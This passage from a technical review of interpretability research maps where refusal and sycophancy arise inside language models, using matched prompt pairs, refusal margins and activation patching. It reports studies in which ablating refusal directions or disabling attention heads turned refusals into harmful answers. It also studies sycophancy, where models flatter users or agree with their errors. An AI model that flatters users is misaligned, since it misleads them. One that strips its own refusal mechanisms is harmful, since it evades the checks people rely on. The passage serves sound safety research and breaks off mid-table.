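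Even when a harmful and a harmless prompt match perfectly in form and topic, the model usually both recognises harm and refuses in response to only the harmful one. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so such a pair changes two things at once. One remedy is to compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which sorts activations into regions, supports this approach. In that paper, 75 of the 78 harmful prompts that a Llama model answered still fell into regions that contained only harmful prompts, as did 32 of 34 for a Gemma model. Both sides of such a comparison therefore carry a signal of harm, although the requests may still differ in severity and topic.

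### Pairs for sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes, needs different prompt pairs because the request itself can be harmless. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) keep the user's question the same and change an instruction that calls for a sycophantic or non-sycophantic answer. This controls for topic, but the components that differ may be the ones involved in following an instruction to flatter, and the model may use others when it flatters unprompted.

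In Pandey (2026), *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, the user states an opinion about a trivia question in a fixed template with no such instruction, and only the correctness of the opinion changes. This contrast should therefore pick out heads that respond to falsehood, whether or not they influence agreement. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 top-ranked heads for this contrast were also among the top 15 for a contrast between true and false statements. Pandey used different facts for the two contrasts, so the overlap cannot come from shared names or subjects. The evidence that the shared heads affect behaviour comes from silencing them, which raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy almost unchanged, at 69% before and 70% after.

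Genuine agreement, where the user is right, is a further confound. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering a Qwen model along a direction for sycophantic agreement had little effect on genuine agreement. Prompt pairs that only contrast agreement with disagreement would mix the two behaviours, so the set needs cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues changed one word of the user's opinion, from "I love this haiku" to "I hate this haiku", and asked for a critique. On these prompts, steering a random 3% of the attention heads made the critique harsher every time. On a different sycophancy dataset, steering carefully chosen heads worked in only 10% to 30% of cases. The haiku pair may have captured the sentiment of the user's message more than the tendency to defer to the user.

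### Random noise, and what earlier work found

Meng et al. (2022) corrupted the input with noise, which avoids having to write a second prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared noise with word swaps. The models it tested are now very old, but the comparison explains why most later studies prefer matched prompts.

When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important at their peak as swaps did. The choice between noise and swaps also changed the results in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had mapped the circuit for this task, including three heads that copy the recipient's name. On intact sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the recipient. Swapping the names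 preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged. Under noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the names, with 0.26 on the recipient and 0.21 on the other. Noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removed the information, so restoring one component could no longer repair the answer properly. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible and noise only where no comparable word of equal length exists.

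Their choice of which word to swap also mattered. When they changed the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three name-copying heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Each swap traces a different piece of information through the network. In a refusal study, swapping the verb of a request may therefore lead to different components than swapping its object, and both results can be correct.

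### Separate data for fitting, selecting and testing

In these studies, researchers typically fit a direction or ranking, select the best layer or circuit size, and test the result. If they use the same prompts for all three steps, the final score will be too favourable, because they picked the candidate that happened to do well on those prompts.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divided 748 questions per behaviour into five groups before running any circuit experiments. They used 256 to compute the directions, 64 to choose where to intervene, 64 to score connections, 64 to choose the size of the circuit, and the remaining 300 to test behaviour. The final circuit tests used 64 of those 300. Both versions of a paired question stayed in the same group and counted as one question, because the two versions are not independent evidence.

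Randomly splitting prompts into training and test sets is not enough if the prompts resemble each other. Wang and colleagues' probes scored at least 98.8% on unseen prompts from the datasets used for training, but between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two other datasets. A stricter test holds out whole categories of harm. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) fitted directions on ten categories and tested them on four others: drugs, cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and fraud. They also ran a version of the test that held out one category at a time.

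Testing on held-out categories can expose a direction that represents only one category, such as malware, but it cannot reveal a confound that runs through every category. Foo and Lee built all their harmless prompts from a fixed set of templates, so a direction that partly represents the templates would pass the test.

### The first-token refusal margin

The cheapest score uses only the model's predictions for the first token of its answer. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a list of tokens that open refusals, such as "I" or "Sorry", and $\mathcal{C}$ a list of tokens that open compliant answers, such as "Sure" or "Here". If $z_t$ is the model's raw score, or logit, for token $t$ on prompt $x$, then Foo and Lee define the refusal margin as:

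$$G = \log \frac{\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \exp(z_r)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(z_c)}$$

The model converts logits into probabilities by dividing each logit's exponential by the same total, which cancels in the fraction. The margin therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two lists' total probabilities, $\log(P_{\mathcal{R}}/P_{\mathcal{C}})$. Increasing the margin by 1 multiplies this ratio by about 2.7.

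This margin differs from the log-odds that Arditi and colleagues used, which compare refusing tokens with all other tokens. Suppose refusing openers have a total probability of 0.2, complying openers 0.1, and unlisted tokens 0.7. The margin is log(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, which indicates refusal, while the log-odds are log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, which indicate the opposite. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses a third version, which subtracts the average log-probability of five complying words from that of five refusing words, so a rare word counts as much as the model's usual opener. Scores from different versions are not interchangeable, even when they are all called refusal margins.

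Researchers should fix the tokens they compare before they intervene. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) does this because the strongest rival to a given token may otherwise change between runs, and the scores would then compare different pairs of tokens. Researchers should also check their token lists against real answers, since "I" could open a refusal or an offer to help. In Foo and Lee's main model, all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I", so the list worked for that model.

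The older experiments by Zhang and Nanda show why a difference in logits is usually a better measure than a probability. Two heads in GPT-2 small work against the correct name. After a swap, the correct name's probability was only 0.03, so patching in either head could lower it by at most 0.03, and a search using probability missed one of them. A search using the logit difference found both, because that difference can keep falling when the probability is near zero. Probability would be a poor measure for the same reason on a harmless prompt where the model is already very unlikely to refuse, because a component that suppresses refusal further would barely change it. The logit difference also cancels the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names equally.

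Different scores sometimes give nearly the same result. *Weight Patching* (2026) ranked components of Llama-3.1-8B by their effect on an internal vector and again by their effect on the whole distribution of next tokens. On a task about capital cities, the two rankings highlighted nearly the same heads and neurons. Repeating a search with a second score directly tests whether the result depends on the choice of score.

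### Behaviours spread over a long answer

A first token reveals little about whether an answer is sycophantic or written in verse. A researcher can instead store two complete answers, one with the behaviour and one without, and measure which the model considers more likely. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use this score for a question $q$ under instruction $c$:

$$M(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_t \log p\big(a^{\text{syc}}_t \mid c, q, a^{\text{syc}}_{<t}\big) - \operatorname*{mean}_t \log p\big(a^{\text{norm}}_t \mid c, q, a^{\text{norm}}_{<t}\big)$$

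Here $a^{\text{syc}}$ is the stored sycophantic answer and $a^{\text{norm}}$ is the normal one. At each position $t$, the model receives the stored answer up to that point and assigns a probability to that answer's next token. Averaging over tokens keeps the longer answer from scoring lower just because of its length. Across 64 questions, the score was 0.25 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.15 under the opposite one, a gap of 0.40 to explain using interventions.

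Generative causal mediation, the method of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, uses such likelihoods to search for attention heads. For each pair, the team stores the model's own answers to both prompts. They then patch one head's output $z$ from the contrasting run into the original one and compute:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \log \pi(r_{\text{contrast}} \mid p_{\text{orig}}, z \leftarrow z_{\text{contrast}}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{orig}} \mid p_{\text{orig}}, z \leftarrow z_{\text{contrast}})$$

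$\pi$ gives the probability of a whole answer $r$, and $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the original prompt. A high value means that changing this one head moves the model towards the contrasting answer. The formula does not subtract the unpatched run's score, but this does not affect the ranking because that score is the same for every head.

The team ranked heads on 50 pairs for each of three behaviours: refusal, reduced sycophancy and writing in verse. They then steered the top-ranked heads in three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads, the method succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 34% for heads chosen with probes and 27% for random heads. Ranking heads by knockout, which needs no contrasting prompt, did no better than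 choosing them at random, at 26%. This is good evidence that the matched prompt helps the search.

The patching method was not always better. With one steering method, heads chosen with probes produced verse 45% of the time in Qwen1.5-14B, against 20% for heads chosen by patching. These averages also come from the prompts the team had used to choose the heads. On other datasets, with the best choices for each model and behaviour, success ranged from 40% to 80% for refusal and from 20% to 80% for verse. In some models, steering every head worked equally well, so steering could succeed without localisation.

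A fixed continuation captures more of the answer than a first token does, but it is only one of many possible answers. An intervention could make the model refuse in different words while hardly changing the likelihood of the stored refusal. The model also never writes the answer itself, because it predicts each token from the stored text.

### Judging what the model writes

Only the full answer shows what a user would receive. Reading thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so most studies have another model judge them, which can introduce errors.

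*PowerBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to requests that would shift power, checked its judge against human annotators on 60 answers. A majority of annotators marked six answers as harmful and the judge marked none, yet the two agreed on 90% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0. Raw agreement can hide the same failure in studies of safety edits whenever most answers fall into one class. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge reached 94.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.90 on 97 answers. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges become less reliable on answers from models or attacks other than those used to validate them. An edited model may write unusual text, so a study needs to check its judge on the edited model's answers.

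Full answers can differ sharply from what internal measures suggest. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) edited models that had failed to recall a fact. The edit produced the right first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of these failures, but the whole answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu removed the refusal direction throughout Qwen2.5-7B and measured average log-odds of −12.6 for a refusing first token, or a probability of about 3 in a million. The model still refused 6.3% of harmful prompts in one test of full answers and 31.3% in another. A model can begin without a standard refusal phrase and decline later.

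### A worked case: refusal in audio models

Foo and Lee studied models that accept speech, which developers build by attaching an audio front end to a text model already trained for safety. If the combined model refuses a harmful spoken request, the refusal might depend on a signal in the front end or on the text model. The study shows how much a conclusion can depend on both the prompt pairs and the score.

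The team took 588 harmful prompts in 14 categories from three standard benchmarks and paired each with a harmless prompt from the same area. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. A synthetic voice read every prompt aloud. At each site in the model, the team computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless recordings. They then removed that direction at that site alone and measured the change in $G$ on held-out categories.

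In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose text model has 28 layers, removing the direction changed the margin by −2.51 at layer 14, −7.10 at layer 16, −9.19 at layer 17 and −5.43 at layer 20. The change at layer 16 divides the ratio of refusing to complying openers by about 1,200. At the projector, which passes the audio signal to the text model, the change was only −0.013. The model was still using the audio, since setting the audio encoder's output to zero changed the margin by −4.7 in a small test. Foo and Lee conclude that the margin depends on directions in the middle and later layers of the text model and that the directions they tested at the projector matter little, but they do not claim to have found where the model computes refusal.

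The harmful requests were natural commands, while the harmless ones came from templates. When the team recomputed the direction with naturally written harmless prompts from another dataset, XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, a division by about 6 instead of 1,200. Much of the original effect may therefore reflect the form of the prompts. The −1.79 is not a pure measure of harmfulness either, because XSTest's harmless prompts were deliberately written with alarming words and do not match the harmful requests by topic. The team also computed directions between two sets of harmless prompts, which changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, slightly more than the effect that remained with the XSTest prompts.

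The design of the prompt pairs changed the size of the effect far more than its location. With the natural prompts, removing the direction at layer 8 changed the margin by only −0.03, so removing it at layer 16 still had about 60 times the effect.

At layer 8, projecting activations onto the direction ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 99.7% of the time. Yet ablating the direction there changed the margin by only −0.10, about one seventieth of the effect at layer 16. The templates probably made the prompts easier to separate. Layer 8 may also contribute in a way that a single ablation misses, because later layers could restore the signal. Ablating the directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed the margin by −6.01, but this does not prove that later layers restored the signal, since layer 15 has a large effect of its own.

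**Restoring one coordinate.** Before ablation at layer 16, the team recorded how far each prompt's activation extended along the direction at the last position of the prompt. They then removed the direction and added this one number back along it at every position. The share of the lost margin that returned was:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{G_{\text{restored}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}$$

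The average recovery was 0.950, compared with 0.000 for a random direction. The high value is partly due to the test's design, because adding the number back almost recreates the original activation at the last position, where the model predicts its first answer token. One shared number could replace the separate values at earlier positions, so those separate values matter little for the margin. This does not show that refusal as a whole depends on a single number.

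**Text and speech.** The team also computed a direction from the written prompts. Removing it while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction, which supports the view that the audio model inherited this mechanism from its text model. Removing the speech direction while the model processed text had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. All recordings were word-for-word readings of the written prompts, so the model might form an internal transcript and then treat it as text. Rewording the spoken prompts preserved 75% of the effect, so shared wording alone does not explain it.

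After measuring the margin, the team had the models write full answers and used a classifier to count how many refusals ablation had turned into harmful answers. The table covers the four models they tested on held-out categories.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused before ablation | Average margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
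| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox had the largest change in margin of the four models but gave far fewer harmful answers than Qwen2.5-Omni. This may be partly because its margin started at 13.12, so a drop of 7.69 would still leave refusing openers well ahead. The same subtraction would leave DeSTA2.5 above zero and Voxtral and Qwen2.5-Omni below zero. These estimates are rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. They also don't explain why Voxtral gave fewer harmful answers than Qwen2.5-Omni, even though its margin would end up further below zero.

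In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee compared the sign of the first-token margin with judges' labels for 180 full answers. The sign matched the label for 81% of all answers and for 97% of those with a margin above 3 or below −3. Agreement fell to 70% on the 60 answers written after ablation, most of which had margins near zero. The margin was therefore least reliable on the answers where it was meant to measure the effect of ablation.

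## Patching activations between matched prompts to find responsible components

With matched prompts and a score, a researcher can test components one at a time by swapping their outputs between the two runs. Two studies used this method to examine refusal in detail. Frank (2026) traced refusal to one mid-network attention head that triggers a chain of later heads. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) concluded that attention layers detect harm and MLP layers turn the detection into refusal.

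### The procedure

1. Run the model on the harmful prompt and store the output of every component at every token position.
2. Do the same with the harmless prompt.
3. Run the harmful prompt again, but replace one component's output with its stored value from the harmless run. Later components recompute from the changed residual stream. The fall in the score measures necessity.
4. Run the harmless prompt again with the component's stored value from the harmful run. The rise in the score measures sufficiency.
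5. Divide both changes by the difference between the two unpatched runs, then repeat for the next component.

Heimersheim and Nanda call step 3 noising and step 4 denoising. After step 5, a value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it moved the score to that of the other run. Values below 0 occur when a component works against the behaviour.

The formulas in the first section used a refusal score. Frank uses the likelihood of a stored answer instead. For each pair $i$, the model first writes a short answer to the control prompt $c_i$. Then $\ell_i(p)$ is the average negative log-likelihood per token of that same answer after prompt $p$, so a higher value means a less likely answer. The sensitive prompt $s_i$ normally makes the ordinary answer less likely, which gives a positive gap $G_i = \ell_i(s_i) - \ell_i(c_i)$. For a head $h$:

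$$\text{necessity}(h) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_i\big[\ell_i(s_i) - \ell_i(s_i;\, h \leftarrow c_i)\big]}{\operatorname{mean}_i G_i}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}(h) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_i\big[\ell_i(c_i;\, h \leftarrow s_i) - \ell_i(c_i)\big]}{\operatorname{mean}_i G_i}$$

Here is an example with three pairs and invented scores.

| Pair | Sensitive prompt | Control prompt | Sensitive prompt, head from control run | Control prompt, head from sensitive run |
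|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.21 |

The gaps are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which add up to 3.1. Patching the sensitive runs lowers the scores by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, so necessity is 0.35/3.1, or 11.3%. Patching the control runs raises them by 0.1, 0 and 0.01, so sufficiency is 0.11/3.1, or 3.5%. Averaging before dividing keeps the third pair, which has almost no gap to explain, from distorting the result. Its own necessity is 50%, so averaging the three separate percentages would give 23.3%.

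The procedure is simple but requires many runs. Frank counts four runs per head for each pair of prompts, so testing all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on 120 pairs would take about 550,000 runs. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise starting with large parts of the network and moving to smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, patched whole layers first, ranked the parts of the five most important layers with a fast approximation, and then patched the MLPs and the five top-ranked heads exactly.

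High sufficiency is also easy to misread, because a component's stored output already includes the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron recognises the combination. Supplying the neuron's output alone restores the answer, even though the model normally needs the head too. Denoising finds a set of components that the whole signal passes through, and that set may be only the last step of the circuit.

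### Why the two directions give different numbers

The toy wirings in the first section showed that necessity and sufficiency can disagree. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact expression for the difference. In the notation of that section, with $S_+$ and $S_-$ for the scores on the harmful and harmless prompts, it is:

$$\mathrm{INT} = S_{+} - S_{+}[A \leftarrow A_{-}] - S_{-}[A \leftarrow A_{+}] + S_{-}$$

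This interaction is the fall from noising minus the rise from denoising. Dividing it by the gap gives necessity minus sufficiency. For head A, the interaction is 0 where the two heads' effects add, 10 where both heads are needed, −10 where either head is enough, and −7 where B backs up A. A positive value means the component has a larger effect when the rest of the network is processing the harmful prompt, and a negative value means it has a smaller one.

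The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are close. In GPT-2 small, the two directions ranked attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15 when the task was to identify who receives something in a sentence and the comparison prompt contained different names. On the same task in GPT-2 small, patching the head that ranked first by denoising changed the logit difference by 2.58. Patching it in the other direction changed the difference by 0.29, which ranked it 12th. These models are old, but the algebra applies to any network. A study that patches in only one direction can miss a head that would rank first in the other.

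The effects of single components also may not add up to the effect of a group. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 26 heads in GPT-2 small's known circuit for this task at once, the logit difference fell by about 4.8. When they patched all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.7. The remaining heads helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was patched.

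### Frank's four methods

Frank's main test case is political censorship. The largest set of prompts has eight pairs for each of 15 topics that are sensitive in China. One pair consists of a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and a question about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. A second set of 120 pairs covers harmful requests, most of them from HarmBench. Frank combines four methods to find which components turn the detection of a sensitive topic into refusal, because each addresses a different part of that question.

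*Output attribution* estimates how much each component directly pushes the model towards a refusing first token. Let $x_c$ be what component $c$ writes to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, $u_t$ the vector that the model uses to score token $t$, $\mathcal{R}$ a set of refusal tokens, and $a$ the first meaningful token of the control answer. Then:

$$\text{attribution}(c) = \Big\langle \Lambda(x_c),\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} u_r - u_a \Big\rangle$$

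$\Lambda$ applies the model's final rescaling, with the scale fixed at its value for the full stream. Frank computes this number for both prompts and subtracts the control value from the sensitive one. Since the final stream is a sum of writes, two ordinary runs give the attribution of every component. But the number measures only a component's direct effect on the output, so a head that matters only because later heads read its output can score close to zero.

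*Directional intervention* changes one head. Frank takes a fixed direction that separates sensitive from control prompts in the residual stream and finds the direction $q$ in the head's own activation $z$ that best reproduces it. The intervention is then:

$$z' = z - \alpha\,(q^\top z)\,q, \qquad \alpha = 5$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the intervention would remove the signal, as directional ablation does. With $\alpha = 5$, a reading of 1 along $q$ becomes −4, so the intervention reverses the signal and makes it larger. A strong effect shows that the model responds to this direction in this head, but not how much the head contributes in normal use, because the head may never produce such a value.

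*Interchange* is the patching procedure described above, with replacement values taken from a real run. Frank exchanges the head's output at every token position shared by the two prompts. A head with positive necessity and positive sufficiency counts as a candidate trigger, or *gate*. A head with necessity but little sufficiency counts as a candidate *amplifier*, which strengthens the signal but cannot start it.

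*Knockout* tests whether later heads depend on the gate. Frank sets the gate's output to zero and remeasures the output attribution of selected later heads. If their contributions shrink, they depend on the gate, directly or through other components. The other three methods cannot provide this evidence about connections, although knockout still measures an internal quantity.

### What the methods found in Qwen3-8B

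The four methods produced different rankings. In the table, L17.H17 is head 17 in layer 17, counting from zero.

| Method | Strongest head | Result for L17.H17 |
|---|---|---|
| Output attribution | L35.H25 | 149th of 1,152 heads on 24 pairs, 292nd on 120 pairs |
| Directional intervention | L22.H7 (8.8% of the gap) | Sixth (1.8% of the gap) |
| Interchange, ten heads tested | L17.H17 | Necessity 1.13%, sufficiency 0.34% |
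| Knockout of L17.H17 | Not applicable | Five of six later heads contribute less |

L17.H17 accounts for less than 1% of the output attribution, so a search using only that method would have missed it. Its attribution rank stayed between 277th and 314th when Frank tried four other definitions of the refusal direction. Frank's explanation is that the head starts the refusal signal and later heads carry it. The signal that separates sensitive from control prompts forms at layers 15 and 16, just before this head. The head attends mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on control prompts, while the later heads attend mostly to formatting tokens.

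The effect of about 1% is small, but it is real on these prompts. To check that it wasn't noise, Frank ran 10,000 simulations. For each pair, a simulation randomly kept or reversed the signs of both of the head's effects together. Frank then multiplied the average necessity by the average sufficiency, counting negative averages as zero. The real product was about 70 times the simulated average, and no simulation reached it. Because Frank had picked the strongest of ten heads, he also compared the result with the best head in each simulation, and it still held.

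The knockout results are less uniform. Knocking out L17.H17 reduced the contributions of five later heads but increased that of the sixth, L22.H6. L22.H7 lost the most (−0.028, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to −0.020), while two of the other losses had intervals that barely exclude zero. For comparison, Frank also knocked out ten random heads at similar depths on 20 pairs. Knocking out L17.H17 suppressed the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for the random heads and 7.7% for the most disruptive of them. This supports a special role for L17.H17, but the margin over the most disruptive random head is modest and the sample is small.

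### Small effects and preselected candidates

Frank screened all 1,152 heads by output attribution, then used directional intervention on 24 pairs to choose the ten heads tested by interchange. L17.H17 is therefore the strongest candidate among ten, and some of the other 1,142 heads may have a larger effect. This preselection is a particular problem for a study of gates, since a gate can by definition have little direct influence on the output. The choice of screen matters. In Llama-3.3-70B, output attribution led Frank to a head in layer 77 with a necessity of 1.3%, while a different screen led to a head in layer 26 with a necessity of 2.0%, although the second head's average sufficiency was slightly negative.

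The size of the gap also makes the percentages hard to interpret. Frank's published figures imply that in Qwen3-8B each token of the ordinary answer was on average roughly 140 times less likely after the sensitive prompt, a drop of about 4.9 in natural-log probability. Refusal cannot account for most of this. An automated count found that the model refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. Two human raters, who were less strict about what counted as a refusal, found 22 and 44 in a later run on 120 prompts, which is still a minority. An answer about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely reply to a question about Tiananmen Square whether or not the model refuses. Much of the gap is probably due to the difference in topic, so L17.H17 may account for more than 1% of the part that concerns refusal. For the same reason, a head that only passes on information about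 the topic could show some necessity and sufficiency. The knockout and the attention patterns make that explanation less likely for L17.H17 but don't exclude it.

Single heads also have small effects on a different measure. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tested whether patching one head could turn a refusal into an answer. The strongest heads did so for 3 of 49 wrongly refused harmless requests, and none of the 15 heads tested did so for any of 10 harmful requests. The experiment patched only the last token position and counted only complete changes of decision, so it would miss a head that weakens refusal without ending it. Even so, these results and Frank's make it unlikely that a single head decides refusal in the models tested.

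### Results in Phi, Gemma and nine other models

Frank repeated all four methods in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

| Model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In Phi and Gemma, the candidate gate also had the strongest effect under directional intervention, but in Qwen a later head did. Later heads again depended only partly on the gate. In each model, one later head contributed more after the knockout, and in Phi this was L16.H13, which Frank describes as the top amplifier. Compensation could explain the increase, but the increase doesn't fit a simple chain in which the gate drives every amplifier.

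In Gemma, Frank included two heads that come before the gate and so cannot depend on it, which provides a check on the method. The measured contribution of one still fell by 0.001, because the knockout changes the final stream and therefore the rescaling in the attribution formula. So very small changes may not reflect a connection between heads. The contributions of the two later heads that Frank counts as weakened fell by 0.005 and 0.010, well above this artefact.

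Frank ran the first three methods, but no knockouts, on nine more models with up to 72 billion parameters. The selected heads had necessities between 1.0% and 4.7%. In all four families where Frank compared a smaller and a larger model, the strongest single-head effect of directional intervention was weaker in the larger one. It fell from 0.906 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.016 in Qwen2.5-72B. Necessity did not always fall with size, and in Qwen3 it rose from 1.1% at 8 billion parameters to 3.2% at 32 billion. These screens identify heads for further tests but don't show that the same circuit exists in every model.

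When Frank gave the three main models the same requests in encoded form, the gate's measured influence fell in all three, so a map made with ordinary text may not hold for unusual inputs.

### From internal scores to full answers

The evidence so far concerns internal measures. To test whether the heads also affect the model's written answers, Frank had Phi-4-mini answer 120 harmful requests under six conditions. Human raters, who did not know which condition each answer came from, labelled 33 answers from each condition as refusals or non-refusals. The first two raters agreed on 194 of the 198 answers.

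| Heads disabled in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| L13.H7 only | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Disabling the candidate gate barely changed the refusal rate, but with 33 answers, the result is compatible with anything from a small increase in refusal to a drop of 15 percentage points. Disabling ten heads across layers removed most refusals. Of the 15 prompts that the raters labelled both with and without this intervention, 11 changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way.

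Removing the ten heads together can have a large effect even if removing any one has almost none and the heads don't interact in a special way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses with a margin of 6 and each head contributes 0.7 of it. Removing one head leaves 5.3, so the model still refuses, but removing all ten leaves −1, so it doesn't. A yes-or-no measure of refusal doesn't show each head's contribution until the total removed exceeds the margin. The interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe may also play a part, and might help explain why disabling 26 heads had less effect than disabling ten.

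The test shows that attention heads in several layers of Phi together control much of its refusal. It is weaker evidence for the particular heads that Frank selected, because none of the six conditions disabled ten random heads. Frank also chose the answers for labelling after generating them, though without looking at their text or labels. The raters recorded only whether each answer was a refusal, so a garbled answer and a helpful one could both count as non-refusals.

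Internal results did not always match the models' behavior. In Gemma, the knockout had revealed connections, but intervening on all the selected bands of heads left 29 of 30 refusals in place. In Phi, Frank compared changes in an internal reading along the detection direction with human labels. The correlation was 0.43 across all conditions but −0.09 once differences between conditions were removed. The reading could separate strong interventions from weak ones but could not predict which prompts an intervention would affect.

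### Attention that detects harm, MLPs that write refusal

Weng and colleagues worked with whole attention and MLP layers instead of single heads. They compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and the version its developer trained to follow instructions. The prompts were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones with a similar sentence structure.

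They measured recognition and refusal at every attention and MLP layer. To measure recognition, they trained a probe to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only what the layer adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they used the previous section's margin between refusing and complying tokens, but computed it partway through the network by applying the model's output layer to the residual stream there. The change in the margin across a layer is that layer's *refusal writing*. Its harm-selective writing is the change on harmful prompts minus the change on harmless ones, so an MLP that raises the margin by 3 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless ones has a harm-selective writing of 2.

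Averaged over layers, probes detected harm better from attention output than from MLP output in all 36 models, with the largest advantage in early layers. But MLP layers contributed more than attention layers to the refusal direction in all 18 instruction-tuned models. Training increased the MLP contribution in every pair of base and instruction-tuned models, but did not systematically improve the probes. The base models could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and training mainly strengthened the link between that distinction and refusal. Arditi and colleagues likewise found that the refusal direction responds to harmful prompts before any safety training.

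Weng and colleagues also report that refusal writing moves towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP writing in base models and 64% after training. This finding is less secure because the main comparison used different prompt formats for the two models in a pair and measured them at different positions. When the team gave both models the same text in six pairs, MLP writing still increased in all six, but the share from the last quarter rose in only two.

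In six models that can reason before answering, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the chain of thought, but the refusal signal the MLPs wrote stayed weak until the answer began, then rose sharply. The same rise occurred with reasoning switched off, so it does not depend on a chain of thought.

The refusal-writing score, like Frank's output attribution, measures contributions without intervening on them. It also gives higher scores to layers whose contributions the output layer can decode directly, so it may underrate early layers that the model depends on. The claim that attention passes information to MLPs therefore needs a causal test.

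### Patching upstream and restoring downstream

Suppose that patching attention in the middle of the network makes a model refuse a harmless request. The signal might pass through later MLPs, or it might reach the output by another route. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases, because all later components recompute. Weng and colleagues separated them with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt without changes, giving the refusal margin $S_{\text{clean}}$.
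2. In the second run, the team replaces the outputs of selected attention layers with those from the matched prompt, giving $S_P$.
3. In the third, they make the same replacement but also reset the outputs of selected later MLP layers to their values in the clean run, giving $S_{P+D}$.

The total effect then splits into a blocked and a remaining part:

$$\underbrace{S_P - S_{\text{clean}}}_{T} = \underbrace{S_P - S_{P+D}}_{B} + \underbrace{S_{P+D} - S_{\text{clean}}}_{R}$$

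In a hypothetical example, the margin is −4 in the clean run, 1 after the patch and −2 after the restoration, so $T$ is 5, $B$ is 3 and $R$ is 2. The later MLPs account for 60% of the effect, and the remaining 40% reaches the model's output without any change in those MLPs' outputs.

The team chose the layers in advance and patched 100 pairs per model in both directions. They intervened only at the position just before the answer. The table covers the four models with reasoning switched off or absent. The last two columns show the number of answers out of 100 in the clean run, after the patch, and after the restoration.

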